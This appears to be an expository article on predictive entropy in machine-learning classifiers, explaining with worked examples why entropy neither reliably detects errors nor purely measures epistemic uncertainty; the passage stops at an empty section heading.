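# Predictive entropy: what it measures, and why it is neither an error detector nor a pure measure of epistemic uncertainty

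## What predictive entropy measures

Predictive entropy is a number that measures how widely a classifier spreads its probabilities over the possible labels. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or heart recording, one of a fixed set of labels. Most modern classifiers compute a probability for every label before choosing one, and the probabilities for one input form its predictive distribution. The entropy is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one label, and highest when every label has the same probability.

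Predictive entropy is not defined in terms of error or lack of knowledge, but people use it as a sign of one or the other when deciding how far to trust a prediction. A clinic might pass high-entropy cases to a doctor because it assumes the classifier is probably wrong about them. An astronomer might take high entropy as a hint that an image is unlike anything in the training data, which would mean the classifier lacks knowledge about it.

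### The formula and what it leaves out

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, introduced the formula in 1948 as part of his theory of communication. He imagined a set of possible events with known probabilities, and nothing else to go on, and asked for a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. He required three things of it. Small changes in the probabilities should produce only small changes in the measure. Among equally likely events, more events should mean more uncertainty. And breaking one choice into two successive choices should leave the total unchanged, provided that the second choice counts only as often as it arises. Take three events with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Choosing among them should carry the same uncertainty as a fair coin toss followed, half the time, by a second choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. (Both routes come to about 1.46 bits.) Shannon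 proved that, up to the choice of unit, only one formula meets all three requirements:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of label i, and the sum runs over all K labels. The quantity −log pᵢ grows as pᵢ shrinks, so it measures how surprising label i would be. Entropy is the average surprise, with each label weighted by its probability. A label with probability zero adds nothing. Shannon thought his proof mainly lent the formula some plausibility, and that the formula's real justification was what one could do with it.

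Entropy is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The minimum is 0, which occurs only when one label has all the probability, and the maximum is log K, which occurs only when the distribution is uniform. Any shift of probability between two labels that brings their probabilities closer together raises the entropy.

Four-label examples make the scale concrete:

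| Predictive distribution | Entropy in bits | Entropy in nats | 2^H (H in bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.69 | 2 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2 | 1.39 | 4 |

In the first row, the favoured label has a surprise of only 0.044 bits and contributes 0.97 × 0.044, or about 0.04. Each of the other three labels has a surprise of 6.64 bits but a weight of 0.01, so together they add about 0.20. The last column gives the effective number of labels, which is the number of equally likely labels that would have the same entropy. Shannon showed that if one draws a long string of N labels from a distribution with entropy H, one can for most purposes treat the possible strings as though there were only 2^(HN) of them, all about equally likely. Each extra label multiplies that count by 2^H, the effective number of labels, which for the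 first row is 1.18 rather than 4.

Suppose that the labels are cat, dog, fox and wolf, and that the photograph shows a cat. A classifier that assigns a probability of 0.97 to cat and 0.01 to each of the other labels has a predictive entropy of 0.24 bits. If it instead assigns 0.97 to wolf and 0.01 to each of the others, its prediction is badly wrong, but the entropy is still 0.24 bits because the sum contains the same four terms in a different order. The formula does not include the correct label, so entropy alone cannot distinguish the two predictions.

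Predictive entropy also doesn't depend on why the probability is spread across classes. If a classifier assigns 0.5 to dog and 0.5 to wolf, the entropy is 1 bit whether the cause is fog hiding most of the animal or a training set with hardly any wolves.

Entropy does not depend on which label gets which probability, and for some purposes this is useful. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) considers a cancer-screening system that should hand a patient over to a doctor when its uncertainty passes some limit. Whether the system leans towards cancer or away from it may not matter for that decision, and entropy does not depend on it. The paper also gives two hypothetical diagnoses of "no cancer", one from a sharply peaked distribution and one from a much flatter one. Entropy distinguishes the two. The top probability (the largest entry in the predictive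 distribution) would too, but entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other labels.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) also derives the formula from a decision problem, which shows more exactly what predictive entropy measures. Someone must announce a probability for every label and then receives a penalty equal to −log of the probability she gave to the label that occurs (the log loss). Her best policy is to announce what she actually believes, and the penalty she should then expect, according to those beliefs, is their entropy. The same reasoning gives a different measure when the penalty changes. If she has to guess a number and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, her lowest expected penalty is the variance.

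So entropy is the average log loss to expect if the labels follow the predictive distribution, which they may not. Suppose the classifier above puts 0.97 on wolf and 0.01 on dog for every photograph in a batch that is half wolves and half dogs. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.24 bits, but the average log loss on the batch is about 3.3 bits. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the general point that acting optimally on one's beliefs implies nothing about how well those beliefs match reality.

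### Where the probabilities come from

Shannon's events came with known probabilities. A classifier's probabilities are estimates, and the way it produces them affects what their entropy can reflect.

In the simplest case they come from one neural network. The network computes a raw score for every label, which practitioners call a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

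pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Exponentiating scores of 4.575, 0, 0 and 0 gives roughly 97, 1, 1 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Only the differences between scores affect the result. If a network scores all four labels at 10 or all four at −10, the distribution is uniform and the entropy is 2 bits. So even if the overall level of the scores carried a clue about how familiar the input was, softmax would remove it before the entropy was computed. *Reconstructing Biological Pathways by Applying Selective Incremental Learning* (2025) uses small language models to sort biological queries into weak and strong affinity. It applies softmax to the two scores, computes the entropy in bits, and runs each query ten times to steady the average.

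The alternative is to average several predictions. An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. Each computes its own distribution for the input, and the predictive entropy is the entropy of their label-by-label average. Bayesian methods compute a similar average using a posterior, a probability distribution over all the weight settings that the training data leave plausible, rather than one fixed value for each weight. Researchers cannot compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so they approximate it. Mohan, Scaife and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification*, fitted a simpler distribution over the weights, drew many settings from it, ran the softmax for each and averaged the results. Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that needs less computation, switches off a random selection of the network's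 units on every pass and averages over the passes. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* combined an ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, using three networks that each made 20 passes over every cell image.

Averaging the predictions of several networks adds a source of spread that a single network doesn't have, which is disagreement between members. Suppose one member of a two-member ensemble gives (0.98, 0.02) and the other gives (0.02, 0.98). The average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit. Two members that both give (0.5, 0.5) have the same average and the same entropy. Predictive entropy therefore can't distinguish confident predictions that conflict from uncertain predictions that match. To separate these cases, researchers subtract the average entropy of the members from the predictive entropy and call the result mutual information.

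### Chance and ignorance

The two ensembles illustrate the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which much of the literature on uncertainty builds on. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, and more data or knowledge could remove it.

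When a coin is known to be fair, the uncertainty about its next toss is purely aleatoric. Heads and tails each get a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, and watching a thousand more tosses changes neither. If the coin's bias is unknown and there is no reason to favour either side, the sensible prediction for the first toss is also 0.5 each, so the entropy is again 1 bit. But with this coin, watching tosses can change the prediction. If 90 of the first 100 land heads, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss rises to about 0.9 and the entropy falls to about half a bit. If heads and tails come out even, the entropy stays near 1 bit, even though the observer has learned a great deal about the coin.

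Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, repeat an everyday example of this. A weather forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she can estimate it at 20% but be quite unsure of that figure because she has little data. The 50% forecast has higher entropy (1 bit versus 0.72), even though she knows less in the second case.

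What counts as chance depends on the information the classifier receives. The true label distribution is how often each label would occur among cases with the same input information. If 70% of patients with the same recorded age and symptoms have influenza, the true label distribution for each of them, given those records, is (0.7, 0.3). Adding a laboratory test to the records would probably sharpen each patient's distribution. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* that when the uncertainty about a heart recording is truly aleatoric, a second opinion on the same recording is in theory useless, and one needs a new recording or a different test. They also point out that filtering the signal more heavily, or using fewer features, reduces epistemic uncertainty but increases aleatoric uncertainty.

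For the patients in the example, no classifier can do better than answering "influenza" every time, which is wrong in 30% of cases. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach from the input, averaged over all inputs, is called the Bayes error. A classifier can therefore still make mistakes when it has nothing left to learn.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that labels given 70% probability are right 70% of the time. But Bhatt and colleagues note that a model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency of each label is perfectly calibrated, even though its predictions give no information about the particular case.

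Researchers often test whether a score such as entropy picks out mistakes by reporting its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong prediction above a randomly chosen correct one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In a study of heart recordings with added noise, de Jong and colleagues noticed that even a classifier that ought to be unsure will sometimes guess correctly, and its justified uncertainty is then counted as a false alarm.

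### How researchers describe the measure

Entropy came into machine learning largely through work on deciding which data to collect. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace this history from Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on experimental design, through David MacKay's 1992 work on choosing training data, to the work of Yarin Gal and his co-workers in 2016 and 2017. Gal and his co-workers popularised the description of predictive entropy as "total" uncertainty, the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. A timeline in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) differs slightly, crediting predictive entropy to a 1965 work by Ash and the additive split to Depeweg and colleagues in 2018.

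Predictive entropy is now in routine use. Among the 53 biosignal papers in their review, de Jong and colleagues cite eight that used it without its two components and only one that used all three quantities. They also criticize the naming, because some papers use "entropy" for the predictive entropy and others use it for the average entropy of the members. Units also vary. Mohan and colleagues, who sort radio galaxies into two types, measure entropy in nats, so their maximum is about 0.693. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) also deals with two-label problems, but its maximum is 1. Other authors divide by log K, which makes the maximum 1 for any number of labels. Readers therefore need to know the base of the logarithm and the number of labels to interpret a reported entropy such as 0.6.

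*Unequal Uncertainty* also sets a threshold on entropy and marks every prediction above it as uncertain for a human decision-maker. With two labels, this is equivalent to flagging a band of probabilities around one half. A threshold of 0.9 bits, for instance, would flag everything between about 0.32 and 0.68.

Papers differ on what predictive entropy measures. Some treat it as a measure of confidence. *Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches* compares three networks that grade eye disease from images and counts one network's lower entropy in its favour. That is hard to justify from entropy alone, since a network can lower its entropy by being more confident in its mistakes. Others, including Mohan and colleagues, follow Gal and call it total uncertainty.

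A third reading, the knowledge reading, attributes high entropy to a gap in the model's knowledge. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) tests whether language models can identify a writer's first language from English prose, and takes high entropy to mean that the model "struggles to attribute the text". The study's results suggest that the text itself may also contain too little evidence. After a language model paraphrased the texts, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-Plus, one of the systems tested, fell from 75.6% to 25.3%. If the paraphrasing removed most traces of the first language, a flat distribution over first languages would accurately reflect the remaining evidence, and a better-informed model would produce one too.

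Researchers who use entropy to spot unfamiliar inputs interpret it the same way. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) uses it as a baseline for this task, on the grounds that images from outside the training distribution often give more uncertain predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* objects that entropy is high for ambiguous inputs as well as unfamiliar ones, so it cannot separate the two and can mislead anyone who uses it this way. The claim to test is that high entropy means the model lacks knowledge, so more data or a better model would lower the entropy.

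Hardly anyone says outright that high predictive entropy means a prediction is wrong, but weaker versions of this claim are common. Mohan and colleagues call a model well calibrated when its low-uncertainty predictions are more likely to be right and its high-uncertainty ones more likely to be wrong. This is a different requirement from matching probabilities to frequencies. *Multi-Scale Attention Networks with Feature Refinement for Medical Item Classification* describes entropy as capturing both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It reports that predictions with an entropy below 0.4 made up 75% of its samples and were more than 93% accurate, with more mistakes among those at 0.6 and above.

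Predictive entropy can be only loosely linked to error. In *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026), a neural network's wrong predictions had a mean entropy of 1.79 and its correct ones a mean of 1.51. The gap was far too large to be due to chance, but some correct predictions had high entropy and some wrong ones had low entropy. The study warns against treating entropy as a deterministic error detector. Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and call it incorrect to associate a model's own uncertainty with its accuracy in the way some well-known work has. The vegetation result is compatible with their objection, because nothing in the definition of predictive entropy guarantees that another classifier will show a similar difference in averages.

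## What the mathematics says about entropy and error

The network in the vegetation study may have produced inaccurate probabilities, which would weaken any link between entropy and error. To examine the link without that problem, suppose that a classifier's predictive distribution equals the true label distribution for every input.

### Error when the probabilities are true

Such a classifier makes the fewest mistakes if it always answers with its likeliest label. The answer is right with a probability equal to the top probability, so the chance of error on that input is

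e = 1 − max pᵢ

The average of e over all inputs is the Bayes error. The chance of error depends on only one entry of the predictive distribution, while entropy depends on all of them.

With two labels this doesn't affect the ranking, because either probability fixes the other. Entropy is then a function of e alone, known as the binary entropy:

h(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e)

In bits, h(e) is 0.08 when the chance of error is 1%, 0.47 at 10%, 0.88 at 30% and 1 at 50%. Entropy increases with the chance of error throughout this range, so sorting two-label predictions by one also sorts them by the other. The two are not proportional, though, because entropy reaches half its maximum when the chance of error is only 11%.

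With three or more labels, the order can reverse. Here are two predictions over five labels:

| Predictive distribution | Entropy in bits | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.77 | 40% |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 50% |

Anyone who used entropy to find the riskier prediction would pick the wrong one, even though both sets of probabilities are exactly right.

Shannon's requirement about successive choices explains the reversal. Treat the label as the outcome of two choices: whether the favoured label occurs and, if it doesn't, which of the others does. The entropy is then h(e) + e × R, where R is the entropy of the other labels given that the favoured one doesn't occur. For the prediction with a top probability of 0.6, h(0.4) is 0.97 bits, and four equally likely alternatives add 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 bits. For the 50/50 prediction, h(0.5) is 1 bit, and R is zero because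 there is only one alternative. R affects the entropy but not the chance of error, which depends only on the favoured label's probability.

The effect grows with the number of labels. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels assigns a probability of 0.9 to one label and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 999. Its entropy is 1.47 bits and its chance of error is 10%. A 50/50 prediction between two of those labels has a lower entropy, 1 bit, but a 50% chance of error.

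### How loose the bounds are

Entropy and the chance of error still constrain each other. R is largest when the K − 1 other labels are equally likely, so

H ≤ h(e) + e log(K − 1)

This is Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano proposed in 1952 and formally published in 1961, according to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012). The five-label prediction with a top probability of 0.6 reaches the limit, so no five-label prediction with that top probability can have more than 1.77 bits of entropy. The inequality also gives the smallest chance of error possible at a given entropy.

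A different bound gives a ceiling on the chance of error. With entropy in bits,

e ≤ H / 2

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved this bound for any finite number of labels. For two labels, they used a graph to show that half the binary entropy is never below the chance of error, and that the two are equal only when that chance is 0 or 50%. For more labels, they merged the most likely label with one other, which leaves a problem with one fewer label and a two-way choice within the merged pair. Weighted by how often each choice arises, the chances of error in the two parts add up to the whole chance of error, and the entropies add up to the whole entropy. If the bound holds for both parts, it holds for the whole, so the two-label result extends to three labels, then to four, and so on.

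The bound is usually named after them, but Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, also credit Baladová and the pair Chu and Chueh. *Analytical Bounds* reports that researchers disagree about who first found an upper bound of this type, and names Kovalevskij, in 1965, as possibly the earliest.

The two bounds leave a wide range of possible error at a given entropy. A five-label prediction with an entropy of 1 bit can have a chance of error anywhere from about 17% to 50%. With 1,000 labels, the range is about 6.5% to 50%. At 2 bits, the Hellman–Raviv upper bound is 100%, so it rules nothing out. Sason and Verdú list another upper bound, 1 − 2^(−H), which is tighter above 1 bit and equals 75% at 2 bits. With five labels and an entropy of exactly 2 bits, the chance of error can be as low as 50%, as with (0.5, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125,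 0.125), or as high as 75%, as with (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0).

The bounds also apply to averages over many inputs, but even with two labels, the same average entropy can occur with different error rates. Suppose a classifier is certain of the label for half the inputs in a batch and gives 50/50 probabilities for the other half. The average entropy is 0.5 bits and the error rate is 25%, exactly the Hellman–Raviv limit. In another batch, every input has the distribution (0.89, 0.11). The average entropy is again 0.5 bits, but the error rate is 11%. So even if a classifier's probabilities are perfect on two datasets, it does not necessarily make fewer mistakes on the one with lower average entropy.

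### Deciding when to withhold an answer

People who flag high-entropy predictions usually want to withhold the ones most likely to be wrong. C. K. Chow derived the optimal rule for this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In his model, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek describe it in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023), a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and withholding an answer has a fixed loss c. The expected loss from answering is e, which is 1 minus the top probability. The classifier should therefore withhold its answer when e is greater than c, or equivalently when the top probability is below 1 − c, regardless of the entropy.

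Withholding answers based on entropy instead of top probability can increase the expected loss. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1 and a withheld answer has a loss of 0.45. Take 1,000 inputs with label probabilities (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and 1,000 that are 50/50 between two labels. Chow's rule answers on the first group, for an expected loss of 400, and withholds on the second, for a loss of 450, which gives a total of 850. A rule that withholds above an entropy threshold can't do the same, because the first group has higher entropy (1.77 bits) than the second (1 bit). It can answer everything or withhold everything, for an expected loss of 900 either way, or withhold only on the first group, for an expected loss of 950.

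This result holds even without a set penalty for withholding an answer. Franc and colleagues also consider a user who wants as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate on those answers below a target, and one who wants the fewest errors while answering a set share of inputs. They prove that the best strategy in all these cases is to rank the inputs by expected loss and withhold answers on those with the highest. They call a score proper if it keeps the inputs in that order. If all mistakes are equally bad and the probabilities are true, 1 minus the top probability is proper for any number of labels. Entropy is proper with two labels, but the reversal example shows that it isn't always proper with three or more.

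When some mistakes are worse than others, entropy and top probability can both fail to track expected loss, even with only two labels. Suppose that missing a cancer carries a loss of 20 and a false alarm a loss of 1. The answer with the lowest expected loss is "cancer" both for a patient with a 10% chance of cancer and for one with a 90% chance, but the expected loss is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The two predictions have the same entropy and the same top probability. Entropy does not depend on which label gets which probability, which suited the screening system in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* but would be a fault here.

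Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how many inputs the classifier rejects at each threshold, without checking the labels. If the stated probabilities are correct, inputs with a top probability of 0.7 are misclassified 30% of the time, so it is enough to count the inputs at each level of top probability. Entropy can't replace top probability in this calculation when there are three or more labels, because inputs with the same entropy can have different chances of error.

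### Mistakes that no score can pick out

Ranking inputs by their chance of error doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. Suppose that 1,000 photographs each truly have a 0.7 chance of showing a dog and a 0.3 chance of showing a wolf, and that the classifier gives exactly those probabilities. It answers "dog" every time and is wrong for about 300 of them. Every prediction has the same entropy, 0.88 bits, so entropy can't separate the wrong answers from the right ones. Its AUROC for detecting errors within this group is 0.5, because the usual calculation counts a tie as half a success.

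The top probability can't separate wrong predictions from correct ones either, and neither could any other score computed from the photographs. The true label distribution already accounts for everything in a photograph, and by assumption it is (0.7, 0.3) for all of them. A score could vary between photographs, but predictions for the ones it ranked highest would still be wrong 30% of the time.

For the same reason, high entropy can't mean that an answer is wrong. With two labels, an answer with the highest possible entropy is right half the time. In the dog and wolf group, an alarm set at 0.8 bits would flag 1,000 answers, about 700 of which would be correct.

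Entropy can help detect errors when some inputs are easier than others. If we add 1,000 photographs with a true distribution of (0.99, 0.01), the classifier makes about 10 mistakes on them, and the AUROC of entropy over all 2,000 photographs rises from 0.5 to about 0.78. No score based on the photographs could be expected to do better, because the probabilities are perfect and entropy ranks two-label predictions by their chance of error. Entropy can therefore have an AUROC well below 1 even when the probabilities are perfect. The hard photographs did not change, so the increase came only from adding easy ones. Error-detection scores for real classifiers also depend on the mix of inputs.

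### When the probabilities are wrong

Real classifiers only estimate the true probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that estimation errors make the rule suboptimal and proposes separate thresholds for different labels. These errors alone don't justify using entropy instead, because entropy is computed from the same faulty estimates.

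To see how far entropy can then be from actual performance, write p* for the true label distribution of an input and q for the predictive distribution. The log loss is −log qᵢ when label i occurs, and label i occurs with probability p*ᵢ, so the expected log loss is

−Σ p*ᵢ log qᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ p*ᵢ log p*ᵢ splits this into two parts:

−Σ p*ᵢ log qᵢ = −Σ p*ᵢ log p*ᵢ + Σ p*ᵢ log(p*ᵢ / qᵢ) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖q)

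H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution, and no classifier can remove it without more information about the input. KL(p*‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using q in place of p*. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p*. The predictive entropy H(q) does not appear in the formula.

The prediction q affects the divergence, but two predictions with the same entropy can have very different divergences. The table shows four predictions for an input with true distribution p* = (0.1, 0.9), whose entropy H(p*) is 0.47 bits.

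| Prediction q | Entropy H(q) in bits | Divergence KL(p*‖q) in bits | Expected log loss in bits | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 5.51 | 5.98 | 90% |
| (0.01, 0.99) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 10% |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 10% |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 10% |

When the second of two labels occurs 90% of the time, the prediction (0.99, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.08 bits but an expected loss of about 6 bits, almost all of it from cases in which the second label occurs. Reversing the two probabilities does not change the entropy but reduces the expected loss to 0.68 bits. The prediction (0.4, 0.6) has twelve times the entropy of (0.99, 0.01), yet it is wrong only 10% of the time because it favours the second label. Once the favoured label is fixed, the chance of error depends only on that label's true probability, not on the probability the classifier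 assigns to it.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) finds a similar split in a modern version of Chow's problem, where the best rule for withholding an answer compares the divergence between the estimated and true probabilities with a threshold that varies by input. The identity explains why the threshold varies. If answering has an expected loss of H(p*) + KL(p*‖q) and withholding has a loss of c, then answering is worthwhile as long as the divergence is below c − H(p*), and H(p*) differs between inputs. Both the divergence and the threshold depend on p*, so neither can be computed from q alone.

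A single confident mistake does not show that a classifier's probabilities are bad. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* reproduces two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabelled, one as a typewriter keyboard with a probability of 83% and the other as a stone wall with 88%. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would be wrong on about one in six of the images it labelled with a probability of 83%. Telling overconfidence from bad luck requires counting mistakes over many images labelled with similar probabilities.

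Calibration is also enough to rescue part of the best case. Suppose that q differs from p* on individual inputs but that, among all the inputs that receive a particular q, the labels occur with the frequencies in q. The true distributions in that group then average out to q. Since the expected log loss is a weighted sum of the true probabilities, its average over the group is −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, which is H(q). In the same way, the group's error rate is 1 minus the top probability. This needs every probability in the distribution to match the observed frequencies, whereas many calibration checks look only at the top one. (A match at the top is enough for the error rate but not for the log loss.)

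Calibration doesn't make entropy useful for ranking inputs by risk, however. The model that always outputs the overall label frequencies, an example from Bhatt and colleagues, gives every input the same entropy. That entropy correctly predicts the average loss but doesn't distinguish riskier inputs from safer ones.

Conversely, entropy can rank inputs well by error rate even when the classifier is poorly calibrated. Suppose a two-label classifier gives a top probability of 0.99 to one group of inputs, on which it is right 80% of the time, and 0.9 to another, on which it is right 70% of the time. It is badly overconfident about both groups, but the group with lower entropy still has the lower error rate. The ranking fails when miscalibration varies enough between inputs to change their order. If the classifier also gives 0.99 to a third group, on which it is right only 10% of the time, entropy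 ranks those inputs among the least likely to be wrong.

### Entropy as an estimate of the model's own loss

The derivation of entropy from log loss is one case of a general rule in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, which also covers the top probability. For any decision and any loss, find the action with the lowest expected loss, calculated as though the predictive distribution were true. That lowest expected loss is the measure of uncertainty for that decision:

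uncertainty(q) = min over actions a of Σ qᵢ × loss(a, i)

Under log loss, the expected loss of the best action is the entropy of the predictive distribution. Under zero-one loss, the action is to name one label, and the loss is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The best action is then to name the most likely label, and the expected loss is 1 minus that label's probability.

This account explains the reversal example. If the task is to name one label, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) has the higher expected loss, 0.5 against 0.4. The order reverses if the task is to state probabilities and the score is log loss, where (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an expected loss of 1.77 bits against 1. Both measures are valid, but zero-one loss is the relevant one for judging whether the label is wrong, and entropy measures expected log loss.

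Predictive entropy can also serve as an estimate of a model's performance. Suppose that a model averages several candidate distributions, as an ensemble does, to approximate the distribution that will supply the test labels. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that predictive entropy is then the best estimate of the model's expected log loss on those labels, if the estimate is based on the model's own weighting of the candidates and judged by squared error. The proof assumes that this weighting is the best information available, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimate will be close. If the model predicts (0.99, 0.01) and the true distribution is (0.1, 0.9), the estimate is 0.08 bits and the actual expected loss is 5.98 bits. Under zero-one loss, the corresponding estimate is a 1% chance of error, while the real chance is 90%.

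Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that a model's uncertainty is not enough to decide whether to trust it, and that the decision needs some check against an outside source. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, take up this point by reversing the roles in the log-loss calculation. They draw labels from the model's distribution and score them with the true probabilities, so that a model pays heavily for putting weight on labels that hardly ever occur. The expected score then does contain the predictive entropy:

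−Σ qᵢ log p*ᵢ = KL(q‖p*) + H(q)

They see this as a better foundation for measures of uncertainty and show that many existing measures follow from it. But it does not let entropy detect errors. In the example, the reversed score is 3.29 bits, of which entropy contributes 0.08 and the divergence 3.21. Alamri and colleagues acknowledge that computing the divergence generally requires knowing the true distribution. Entropy can be computed without labels, but in this example the divergence is the term that reflects the size of the mistake.

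Entropy can be a useful guide to error if a classifier's probabilities are close to the truth. The estimated chance of error, 1 minus the top probability, is off by exactly as much as the top label's probability, so it is then close to the truth too. With two labels, entropy also puts inputs in nearly the right order of risk. With more labels, entropy still limits the chance of error within the Fano and Hellman–Raviv bounds, so groups of inputs with very low entropy must have few mistakes. Both results are about rates over many inputs, and both depend on how accurate the probabilities are, which can't be determined from the entropy.

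## What the mathematics says about entropy and lack of knowledge

Under the knowledge reading, high entropy means the model lacks knowledge, so more data or a better model would lower it. A coin toss is enough to test this claim because it has only two possible labels and we can easily state exactly what an observer knows about it.

### Three coins with the same entropy

This example adds a third coin to the earlier two. The first coin is known to be fair. The second has an unknown bias, and an observer treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The third comes from a magician's box in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, and the observer has seen neither of its faces.

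A second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over candidate label distributions, can represent each of these states of knowledge. For a coin, each candidate is a single number θ, the probability of heads. The fair coin has all its weight on θ = 0.5, the coin of unknown bias has its weight spread uniformly from 0 to 1, and the magician's coin has half its weight on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1. The observer predicts the next toss by averaging θ over the second-order distribution. The average is 0.5 for all three coins, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit for each.

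Averaging discards the shape of the second-order distribution and keeps only its mean. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) compare the coin of unknown bias with the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed. They find it counter-intuitive that a learner who supposedly knows nothing has the same total uncertainty as one who has ruled out almost every possible bias. They allow that the uncertainty about the toss itself may well be the same.

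The difference shows up as soon as someone tosses the coin. Suppose it lands heads:

| Coin | Entropy before the toss | Probability of heads on the next toss | Entropy after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Unknown bias | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.92 bits |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 1 bit | 1 | 0 bits |

Reading entropy as lack of knowledge is right for the magician's coin, since one toss removes all the entropy. It is wrong for the fair coin, and for the coin of unknown bias, whether it is right depends on the bias.

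### Weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes described this problem in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence can raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but in each case the conclusion rests on more evidence. Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a conclusion its weight, and admitted that he was unsure how important it was.

Karl Popper turned the point into an objection, the "paradox of ideal evidence", in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). Someone who knows nothing about a coin gives heads a probability of 0.5. She then receives a report of a very long series of tosses, almost exactly half of which landed heads, and her probability for the next toss is still 0.5. Popper argued that if probability measures rational belief, this excellent evidence has not changed her belief, which seems absurd.

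The second-order distribution shows what has changed. Suppose she starts with the uniform distribution and then sees 500,000 heads in a million tosses. The mean of θ stays at 0.5, but its standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.0005. The philosopher James Joyce argues along these lines in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) that the weight of the evidence affects how concentrated her beliefs about the coin's chance of heads are, and how stable her prediction is when new data arrive. Ten heads in a row would move her prediction from 0.5 to 0.92 if she had seen no earlier tosses, but only to 0.500005 after the million balanced tosses.

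A Bayesian can reply that none of this matters if the observer has to make one choice now. If she takes action a, her expected loss is

average over θ of [θ × loss(a, heads) + (1 − θ) × loss(a, tails)]

Each term is proportional to θ or to 1 − θ, so she can average θ first and get the same expected loss. Two second-order distributions with the same mean therefore give every action the same expected loss. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* relies on this property when it derives entropy from a decision, because the best action depends only on the averaged prediction. If the observer must call the next toss and loses 1 for a wrong call, her expected loss is 0.5 with any of the three coins.

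The reply works only if she cannot get more information first. Suppose she can pay for a test toss before calling. For the magician's coin, the test would reduce her expected loss from 0.5 to 0. For the coin of unknown bias, she would call whichever side the test showed and be right two times in three, so her expected loss would fall to 0.33. For the fair coin, it would stay at 0.5. The test is therefore worth buying for the first two coins at a price of 0.1, but only for the magician's coin at 0.2. Predictive entropy is 1 bit for all three coins, so it can't help her decide whether to buy the test. A doctor who can order another scan, or wait a week before operating, faces the same kind of choice.

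### Splitting predictive entropy in two

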